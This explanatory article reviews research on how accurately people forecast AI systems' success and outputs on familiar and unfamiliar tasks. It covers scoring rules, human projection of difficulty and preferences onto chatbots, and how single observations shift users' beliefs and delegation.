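# How well people predict AI behavior on routine and novel tasks

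## What is being predicted and how accuracy is measured

People who work with an AI system constantly predict what it will do, and they use those predictions to decide which tasks to give it and how closely to check the results. For example, a purchasing manager whose AI assistant has drafted her email every day for months knows roughly which drafts she can send after a glance and which she will have to rewrite. She then gives the same assistant a supplier's contract and asks whether anything in it should worry her. She has never seen it read a contract, but she has to predict how well it will do in order to decide how much of the contract to read herself.

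The manager makes the forecast with her mental model of the assistant, meaning her working idea of how it behaves. A mental model can be useful without including a system's inner workings. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without knowing the thermodynamic cycle behind them. But the model does have to let a person predict what output a given input will produce. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, define a user's mental model as an understanding of the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier work that divided mental models into ideas about an AI agent's overall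 behavior, its knowledge of various topics and its individual outputs. The manager has learned a good deal about the assistant's general behavior from months of email, but almost nothing about its knowledge of contract law.

Someone who asks an AI assistant to review a contract can predict whether it will succeed or what it will say. If she gives it an 80% chance of finding every clause that could hurt her, she is predicting success. If she expects it to describe the automatic-renewal clause as standard, she is predicting output, and she can be right whether or not the clause is standard. Someone who knows the correct answer and correctly predicts the output can also infer whether the assistant will succeed. The reverse holds only for questions with two possible answers, because with more than two, predicting that the assistant will be wrong doesn't specify which wrong answer it will give.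 A success prediction helps her decide how much to check, and an output prediction can help her decide which parts to check.

Researchers have studied how well people predict both whether an AI system will be correct and what it will output. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), which concerned a system that answers questions about pictures, called these tasks failure prediction and knowledge prediction. Work on explanations also measures output prediction, which it calls simulatability. Some tasks have no answer that is correct for everybody, so people can only predict the output. For example, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people which choices OpenAI's GPT-4o would make for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity.

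### Three meanings of "novel"

The contract is new to the manager, but some of the assistant's other users upload contracts all day, and the assistant's training data very probably included many contracts because they are common in public text.

Her email can be the opposite case. Suppose her firm writes internal messages in its own abbreviations. After a year she has watched the assistant handle hundreds of them, so they are routine for her, but almost nobody else sends such messages and the training data can hardly have contained any. A task can also be rare in use but close to the training data. Few people ask an assistant to rank the Greek contingents in the second book of the *Iliad* by number of ships, but the poem and centuries of commentary on it appear throughout the written record.

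When judging people's forecasts, whether a task counts as routine or novel depends on what the forecaster has seen the system do. A routine task is of a kind she has often watched it perform, while a novel task is a task or setting in which she has not watched it work, whether or not its developers trained it on something similar. If a task is new only to her, the system may perform as well as it always has, and the problem is only in her forecast. The system's own performance may change when an input is unlike its training data (an out-of-distribution case, which experimenters can produce on purpose), and this can happen even when the task seems familiar to her.

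An observer also has some evidence when a task is new to her. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes predicting an AI agent's performance on a new task from the agent's past behavior, the behavior of other agents on similar tasks, and the characteristics of the task. The manager has seen plenty of the assistant's past behavior, but only on email. A lawyer at her company might know how other assistants handle contracts. If the task were rare among users generally, she would have trouble finding anyone to ask.

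### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right. If the assistant succeeds on 95% of emails and the manager always predicts success, she is right 95% of the time. Accuracy doesn't account for how sure she was. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If she is well calibrated, the assistant will succeed on about 80% of the tasks to which she gives an 80% chance of success.

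The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, across tasks, of the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squares for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses this version to grade an AI forecasting system.

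A user might predict a 95% chance of success on every task. On routine tasks, where the system succeeds 95% of the time, her squared gap is 0.05² = 0.0025 for each success and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each failure, which averages 0.0475. On novel tasks, where the system succeeds 60% of the time, the same two squares are weighted 60 to 40 and average 0.3625. Predicting 50% on every novel task would have given her a lower average, 0.25.

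| What the user says every time | Routine tasks (95% succeed) | Novel tasks (60% succeed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.3625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The true success rate | 0.0475 | 0.24 |

Her overconfidence explains only part of the deterioration. When someone states the same probability *p* for every task of a kind, and the system succeeds at rate *q*, the average Brier score equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². *Scalable Delphi* (2026) applies this identity to language models' estimates of success rates on cybersecurity tasks. The two terms are 0.0475 and 0 on the routine tasks, and 0.24 and 0.1225 on the novel tasks. Her overconfidence therefore accounts for 0.1225 of the total rise of 0.315. The remaining 0.1925, more than half, arises because a 60% event is harder to predict than a 95% event for anyone who cannot tell one case from another. A study that compared only raw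 Brier scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks could find a large gap even if people understood the system equally well on both.

Her good score on the routine tasks is also less impressive than it looks, because she knows only the base rate, meaning how often the system succeeds on that kind of task overall. She is perfectly calibrated there but can't tell which emails will go wrong. Brier made the same point about rain. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another gets the best score by stating the long-run frequency every time. In his illustration, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, so those forecasters knew something about individual days.

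Suppose one email in ten involves a meeting across time zones, and the assistant gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall success rate is still 95%. A user who has noticed this weakness, and predicts 50% for the time-zone emails and 100% for the rest, scores 0.025. Her score differs by only 0.0225 from that of the woman who always says 95%, even though she understands the assistant far better. With a handful of trials and perhaps one failure among them, an experimenter would struggle to tell the two apart.

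Base rates also account for much of the accuracy of machine forecasts. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) had a language model forecast whether an AI agent would answer questions correctly, then corrected the forecasts using the agent's past results. The corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1797, down from 0.2145 when overall averages were used for every question. Using the average for each question's type achieved 88.9% of that improvement. On one type, where the agent succeeded more than 95% of the time, the type average scored 0.0387 and beat the corrected forecast, which scored 0.0579. The corrected forecast was more useful on a harder type, where failures were more common, scoring 0.2239 against 0.2457 for the type average.

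*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, August 2023), an early public test of human forecasts, used a different score. In this game, players read 28 questions, ranging from the capital of France to chess moves and Wordle, and enter the probability that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered each one correctly. The game uses log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. A 50% forecast gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the outcome. A 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong gives a loss of 6.9, compared with a Brier score of just under 1.

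On the results page at the end of Carlini's game, the other players' average loss is above 0.69, the loss from leaving the slider at 50%, on 26 of the 28 questions. Very confident misses were common enough to dominate these averages, but the averages do not show that most players would have done better by leaving the slider alone. If nine players give 90% to the right outcome and a tenth gives it 0.1%, the group averages about 0.79. The questions are also not a random sample of what people ask for, since Carlini invites players to send in ones that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, and he warns that newer models probably behave much differently. The results also do not separate players who had watched GPT-4 do similar things from players who had not, which is the comparison of interest here.

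### The experiment that would settle the comparison

A direct test would use two kinds of task, such as contracts and travel bookings, and people who have never used the system. A random half of the participants would watch the system handle a hundred contracts and see how each turned out, while the other half would do the same with a hundred bookings. Everyone would then forecast the system's results on the same new cases of both kinds, without feedback and with the system's version fixed. Contracts would be routine for the first group and novel for the second, and the reverse would be true of bookings. Because both groups forecast the same cases, differences in difficulty and success rate would cancel out when the experimenters compare the groups' scores.

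Random assignment matters because people who have experience with an assistant on a task often know the task well too. Most people who have often watched an assistant read contracts know contracts themselves, and that knowledge alone would probably improve their forecasts.

Two changes to the experiment would show what participants had learned by watching the system. The experimenters could choose tasks on which the system succeeds about 75% of the time, so that there are enough failures to predict. They could also tell some participants the success rate for each kind of task before asking for forecasts. If that closed the gap in accuracy between routine and novel tasks, participants would have learned little more than the success rates by watching. Any remaining gap would reflect knowledge of which cases go wrong. Each participant should also predict the system's outputs, since someone who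 can predict whether it will succeed may not be able to predict what it will produce.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) came closest to this. Its 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, in varying order. Before each task and after every trial, they stated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Confidence partly carried over between tasks, so a participant who ended one task 10 points more confident started the next about 3 points more confident. But the assistant's answers were scripted to be correct 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel and 90% on images, so the kind of task and the success rate always changed together. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Each lasted only ten trials, with errors placed at random, so participants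 could learn little beyond how often the assistant was right.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people estimate how many of 12 trivia questions another person or an AI system had answered correctly, over 16 sets in four topics. Two-thirds of the participants learned the true scores as they went. The questions were varied, but every round covered all four topics, so no topic stayed unfamiliar until late in the experiment. The researchers also built the "AI system" from several language models, picked topic by topic to match the scores of human players, so a participant who worked out its strengths was learning about a composite rather than a single model.

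In an output-prediction experiment by Popowski and colleagues, each of 1,250 people studied a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, practiced with feedback, and then predicted which of two unseen posts the algorithm would rank higher. The base rate was the same for every algorithm, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 85% of the time on algorithms that followed a single familiar concept and applied it as a person would, and 54% of the time on the others. Because each participant saw only one algorithm and had already practiced predicting its rankings, the experiment measures how well people predict new cases of a routine task. About 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one. This can happen when someone follows a feature that correlates with the right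 one, such as retweets in a feed sorted by likes. Such a mental model fails when the two features stop correlating, and a test on more of the same posts would not reveal the error.

There is even less evidence from direct comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar observers. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* reports an anecdote in which a researcher who worked on visual question answering predicted the system's failures with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for a computer vision researcher outside that specialty. A study by He and colleagues used a proper sample and found no sign that people with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. However, the study recorded only general use, and even a daily user may never have seen a model divide money between two strangers.

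## First guesses: treating the AI as if it were a person

The purchasing manager has never seen her AI assistant read a contract, but she knows how hard the work is for people. A new employee could find the renewal date, while it takes an experienced lawyer to notice that two clauses on different pages contradict each other. She will probably guess that the assistant is more likely to find the date than the contradiction, because she has no other way to rank the two tasks.

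Her guess is an example of human projection, which means assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for the AI. People can also assume that the AI shares their judgments about which things are similar and which choices are better. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) modeled the idea mathematically and tested it with school mathematics and a parenting chatbot.

### One hidden ability

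Dreyfuss and Raux start from an "ability model," which they adapted from the statistics of school testing. In this model, someone judging a person or a machine assumes that the agent has a single hidden ability, θ, and ranks tasks on one scale of difficulty, δ, instead of estimating performance on each task separately. The chance of success, *p*(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

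They also assume that as tasks get harder, success rates fall for everyone, but proportionally less for able agents. Success on a hard task is therefore better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because able agents hardly ever fail easy tasks.

Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would succeed on 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. She watches it do one task and applies Bayes' rule.

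| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Forecast for a new hard task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy task | 5% | 22% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Failure on an easy task lowers the estimate of a system's ability the most, because a weak system fails easy tasks 20 times as often as a strong one (20% against 1%) but fails hard tasks only twice as often (80% against 40%).

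This is reasonable if the user has ranked the tasks correctly for the agent, but she may not have done so for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty she perceives as λ times the difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times the true difficulty for the AI, where λ is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, she ranks tasks for the AI exactly as she would for a person.

They also give a reason why λ might be high. The user starts by guessing that a task is as hard for the AI as it is for people, then combines that guess with a noisy impression of how hard the task actually is for the AI. The noisier her impression, the more weight she gives the starting guess. Someone who has never watched the system do a task has a very noisy impression, so projection should be strongest on novel tasks. None of their experiments tested this prediction by comparing familiar with unfamiliar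 tasks.

### Forecasting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test the account, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people they could measure. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. Many of the problems were not online, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have trained on those. They recruited adults online to answer the problems, with an average of about 41 people per problem, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong.

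In August 2023 the researchers gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the problems that almost everyone could solve. How hard a problem was for people accounted for 0.2% of the variation in its results.

That December, 911 people forecast ChatGPT's results and another 222 forecast the results of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten school mathematics problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other. They introduced ChatGPT with three sample answers: a cover letter, an explanation of wormholes and a logic puzzle. None of the samples showed school mathematics, so the task was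 novel within the experiment, although some participants had probably tried ChatGPT on mathematics themselves.

For every 10 percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, participants lowered their forecasts by 6.5 points for people and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's actual accuracy hardly changed with how hard the problems were for people. Participants gave it roughly a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their average forecast for ChatGPT, 80%, was still very close to its actual score of 82%.

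The slope seems to have been gentler for ChatGPT at least partly because participants thought it was better at mathematics than other people. Dreyfuss and Raux considered this explanation since a very able agent's performance drops less as problems get harder. They looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, and found that their forecasts for other people had a slope of −0.35, nearly the same as the −0.32 for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have projected more than one would infer from the ChatGPT slope alone.

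The researchers then showed participants one of the agent's results and asked them to revise a forecast for a different, hard problem. (The rule by which people make such revisions is called the human generalization function.) As the ability model implies, forecasts about ChatGPT rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. In the regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised forecasts by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, but a failure on an easy problem lowered them by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

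Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned how well the AI does on each task separately would eventually predict it accurately, but that might take a long time. For a first guess about an unfamiliar task, human difficulty may be the best information she has. Whether it helps depends on how closely the AI's failures follow human difficulty, and in this experiment they didn't follow it at all.

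### Handing over too much

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can survive feedback, so people may not correct a wrong first guess once they see results. For example, a firm might have an AI system that is better than its staff at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. The firm uses the system only for hard tasks and sees it beat the staff. If the firm judges ability on a single scale, it can only conclude that the system is more able and should also be better at easy tasks, so it gives the system those tasks too.

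In the formal version, a choice and a belief keep each other in place when the choice is best given the belief and the belief is the best available explanation of the results the choice produces. If the firm projects fully, dividing the work between staff and AI never meets these conditions, even when it would be most profitable. Using no AI always meets them, because a firm that is pessimistic about AI never sees results that could change its mind.

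An experiment in August 2024 tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. In each of 60 rounds, 30 from each set, participants assigned a problem to a person or the AI and saw whether their choice solved it. They then chose who should do ten more problems from each set. The best choice was a person for the easy set and the AI for the hard set.

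Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with the same system, which the researchers described as a black box without any human reference. With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% for the black box. With Morgan, 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 73% for the black box.

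These figures come from groups of 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in correct choices. The researchers think many people in that sample misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time.

Participants could also choose wrongly for reasons other than projection. A participant who split the easy problems evenly would see about 15 results from people and 15 from the AI, far too few to distinguish 78% from 66% reliably. The mistake also had little effect on the expected score. Giving the AI every problem would produce an expected 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best division and 10.1 for using people throughout. Chance and low stakes can explain why some participants in both groups over-adopted, but not the difference between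 the groups. The black-box description also made people less optimistic about the AI from the start, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for initial beliefs.

### Strange mistakes

The parenting study examined similarity rather than difficulty. The website ParentData.org has a chatbot called Dewey, which compares a parent's question with a set of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. People have vetted every answer, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice that answers a different question.

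If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but she can see how someone might have misread the question. An answer about brands of baby food is equally useless but much odder, and it would be alarming from a human adviser. Dewey, however, matches text using a numerical score that doesn't always agree with human judgments of similarity, so an odd answer doesn't necessarily mean that it fails more often.

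Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real failures. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but judged one a much more understandable mistake. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers, followed by either two understandable failures or two odd ones. The odd failures reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and reduced their trust by 75% more. Both groups were forecasting the same chatbot's success rate, so at least one group's average forecast had to be wrong.

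When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of people who had seen understandable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence.

### Predicting what an AI will choose

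People may also project their own preferences onto an AI when they predict what it will choose for them. In January 2025, He and colleagues had 300 Americans make nine decisions, such as how much to risk or give away, for small amounts of real money. The participants then read a chatbot's instructions, which told it to choose for a busy user, and predicted its average choice in the same decisions. A prediction within 10% earned a bonus.

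One problem was a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives 80 tokens, and if both defect, each receives 70. If only one defects, the defector receives 90 and the cooperator 60. The researchers gave the two moves neutral names so the words would not influence anyone. People cooperated 57.33% of the time and predicted that the chatbot, GPT-4o, would cooperate 51.17% of the time. It actually cooperated 10.08% of the time.

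To compare problems, the researchers defined relative prediction accuracy. Call people's average choice *X*, their average prediction *P* and the AI's average choice *Y*. The measure is

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

The measure equals 1 if the average prediction matches the AI's choice, 0 if it matches people's own choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction was 41.09 points from GPT-4o's choice and 6.16 points from people's, so the measure is 1 − 41.09/(41.09 + 6.16), or 0.13.

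| Problem | People's choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Giving to a stranger, out of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Betting on a 35% chance to triple the stake, out of 100 tokens | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

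The measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems. He and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how closely an AI's choices resemble human ones.

The prisoner's dilemma alone would be weak evidence that people treat the AI as if it were a person. Someone with no idea what GPT-4o would do might guess 50%, and if everyone had, relative prediction accuracy would have been about 0.16, slightly better than the actual result. The gift to a stranger is stronger evidence. GPT-4o gave 49 tokens, so a blind guess of 50 would have been almost exactly right, but people predicted 32, close to the 27 they themselves gave.

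Participants' predictions also tracked their own choices, a pattern that He and colleagues call self-projection. Participants who gave the stranger 10 more tokens than others did also predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. Those who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma predicted a chatbot cooperation rate about 15 percentage points higher than those who defected did. To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers from memory, the researchers included a gift of up to 200 tokens, a decision nobody had faced before. More generous participants still expected the chatbot to give more. Participants' willingness to gamble was a much weaker predictor of how much they expected it to give.

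In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants leaned toward their own choices about as strongly as the earlier ones, but their average predictions were far better. They expected 56.3% of people to cooperate, and 55.3% did. When people lean toward their own choices, their average prediction leans toward the average choice of people like them, which is the right answer for people but can be far off for GPT-4o. The samples differed in age and other characteristics, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but these differences probably don't explain all of it, since the error was 1 point for people and 41 points for GPT-4o.

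On a 100-point scale, people's predictions missed GPT-4o's choices by a little over 30 points on average. Those who used generative AI at least two days a week did better by about a tenth of a point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 33 participants who copied text from the page during the study had errors nearly six points smaller. Some of them may have pasted the problem into a chatbot and so seen an AI do the same task.

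The experiment can't show why people expect human-like choices. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, He suggested that marketing and product design may add to people's general tendency to see human traits in objects and to assume that others share their opinions.

He and colleagues also model how such beliefs affect delegation. Suppose a user loses 1 unit on average if she makes a decision without studying it, and loses the square of the AI's bias if she delegates. If the bias is 2.2 but she notices only half of it, she expects to lose 1.1² = 1.21 by delegating, so she doesn't. Then the developer reduces the bias to 1.8. Now she expects to lose 0.9² = 0.81, and she delegates whenever the effort of studying the problem would be equivalent to a larger loss. When she delegates, her true loss is 1.8² = 3.24, so the better-aligned AI has made her worse off by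 improving just enough for her to trust it.

### Do easy failures drive users away?

If users judge an AI system by a single overall ability, more of them should abandon a system that fails on easy tasks than one that fails equally often on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

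Seeing more failures lowered people's bids, from an average of 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams mattered less. People bid 23 cents after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

This result is evidence against a large effect of easy failures on reliance, but it is compatible with the effect Dreyfuss and Raux measured. They found that an easy failure lowered forecasts by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. A 5-point drop in the chance of winning 50 cents lowers the expected winnings by 2.5 cents, about half the 5-cent difference that Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect.

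Participants may also have learned that the tool failed on the simpler diagrams, which was easy to notice because the ten diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity. A person who noticed this could reasonably bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, so her average bid might not change. Under the ability model, she should instead lose confidence in the tool on all diagrams.

Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people rely on a tool when they have a clear idea of what it can do, and that a human-like pattern of errors is only one way to give them that idea. People know what to expect from calculators, for example, even though calculators are nothing like people. The researchers propose a further experiment in which the pattern of errors is harder to spot.

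Two other results suggest that easy failures did affect what some people believed. Participants who saw them ended with slightly lower expectations of AI in a questionnaire (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The second result is exploratory and needs repeating, but it fits the idea that people project more when they have less other information.

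### How closely AI errors follow human difficulty

In the school mathematics experiment, projection misled people because ChatGPT's errors had no relation to human difficulty. That is not generally true of language models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. It rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, according to how often people would expect an average person to fail it. In all five areas, models were right less often as difficulty rose, and the relationship was strong except for the BLOOM models on addition.

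A person who expects an AI to struggle where people struggle will often be roughly right. Dreyfuss and Raux may have found no such relationship because they tested one model on one subject, using only school test problems. Zhou and colleagues' questions ranged from trivial ones to sums with 100 digits, which makes a relationship much easier to detect.

Both studies found more failures on easy questions than a person would expect. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which a model practically never failed and, with few exceptions, found none. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fails at 3913 plus 92. Someone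 who has seen the AI do the long sum has every reason, under the ability model, to trust it with the short one.

In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check whether models' answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and not only on difficult questions. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe, and both are simple to verify. People also didn't reject answers more often as questions got harder, even though they could tell which questions were hard.

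### Old models and human habits

ChatGPT 3.5 and the other models in these studies are now far behind the best systems. The newest models that Zhou and colleagues tested systematically date from 2023, and their tests excluded systems that reason at length or use external tools. In follow-up notes, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the errors still occurred, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

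A current model would very probably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems. People who made the same forecasts about it would no longer overestimate it on the easiest problems, but they would underestimate it on the hardest by about 35 points instead of 15. Even if people guess the same way, the direction and size of their mistakes depend on the model.

The same goes for GPT-4o's lack of cooperation. He and colleagues gave their problems to three other models from the same period. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini cooperated 93% of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 50%, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro never. Participants didn't know which model they were predicting, so their average answer of 51% was close for Gemini 1.5 Flash only by coincidence, and it was badly wrong for the other three.

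The findings about beliefs don't depend on the models in this way, because participants in both forecasting experiments made their first predictions before seeing any results on the tasks. The slope of −0.32 therefore describes what people expected of ChatGPT in late 2023. Those expectations may have changed as more people have used AI, and someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

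Self-projection is probably the most durable of these findings. Participants in the study by He and colleagues gave widely different predictions of the same average choice, each leaning toward their own preference, so some had to be wrong whatever the model chose. A personalized assistant might reduce the error by learning what its user prefers, but users would still tend to overestimate how well its choices match their preferences when those preferences depend on something they never told it.

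## From one observed answer to the next question

The purchasing manager asks her assistant for the contract's renewal date, and it finds the right one. Her next question is whether the liability clause would protect her company. How well she expects the assistant to answer it depends on how much she thinks the two questions have in common.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave a formal definition of the human generalization function, the rule behind such revisions. Call the assistant *f*, the liability question *x* and the renewal question *x′*. The manager's prior belief, *b*(*x* | *f*), is the chance she gives the assistant of answering the liability question correctly before she has seen it answer anything. Her belief after observation, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the chance she gives it once she has seen its answer about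 the renewal date. The difference is the change in belief:

Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

If she said 60% before and 70% after, the change is 0.10.

She then acts on the belief, for example by delegating every question to which she gives more than an 80% chance. Her choices produce a particular mix of questions, and *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of that mix that consists of question *x*. Vafa and colleagues define human-deployed performance as the share of delegated questions that the system gets right:

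Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over all questions. An ordinary benchmark uses the same sum but gives every system the same mix of questions. In practice the mix depends on what people believe about each system.

### A more capable model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model is therefore at least as good as the first on every question.

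A user tries two models and correctly concludes that the first can only do arithmetic. She sees the second do arithmetic and some advanced calculus and concludes that it can do all of mathematics. Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind.

| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user delegates | 100 arithmetic questions | All 300 questions |
| Correct answers | 100 | 200 |
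| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Human-deployed performance | 100% | 67% |

The second model has the lower score, although it gave her twice as many correct answers. Whether she is worse off with it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful to her, with a net gain of 100 each. If it does more harm than that, she would have been better off with the weaker model. She would do best by using the second model and answering the single-variable questions herself, but the two correct answers she had seen, one in arithmetic and one in advanced calculus, gave her no reason to.

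Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one does at least as well as the other on every question, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. Their proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. No real user would behave like that, so the proof doesn't show how often people's beliefs cause a reversal in practice.

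### Which answers change people's minds

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey in which each participant saw 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers did not name the model. They took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other containing reasoning problems designed to be hard for language models. The data set has 18,972 judgments, of which the last 492 each combine the answers of at least eight people.

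When the researchers paired questions at random, participants usually gave the same estimate before and after seeing the observed answer. The researchers could learn little from these pairs about how people generalize, so they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change someone's mind. Over seven rounds of the survey, they used its predictions to select more of those pairs. As a result, beliefs change far more often in the final data than they would with random pairs.

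BERT became fairly good at predicting which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one test pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler predictor that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 60%, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised that to 69%. People therefore seem to share some sense of which questions are related, beyond their subject labels. But the researchers drew the test pairs from the two extremes of BERT's earlier predictions, so it would probably do worse on ordinary pairs.

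People changed their beliefs more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a correct one. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict belief changes for 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a correct one, and the participants' own answers followed the same pattern. These figures cover only whether a belief changes, not by how much.

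One likely reason is that people expected most answers to be correct, so a correct answer gave them little new information. In one of the predicted examples, a model's correct answer to a basic question about color has little effect on whether people think it can answer a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer makes them much more likely to change their belief. Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model implies this pattern. One participant explained a change of belief by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

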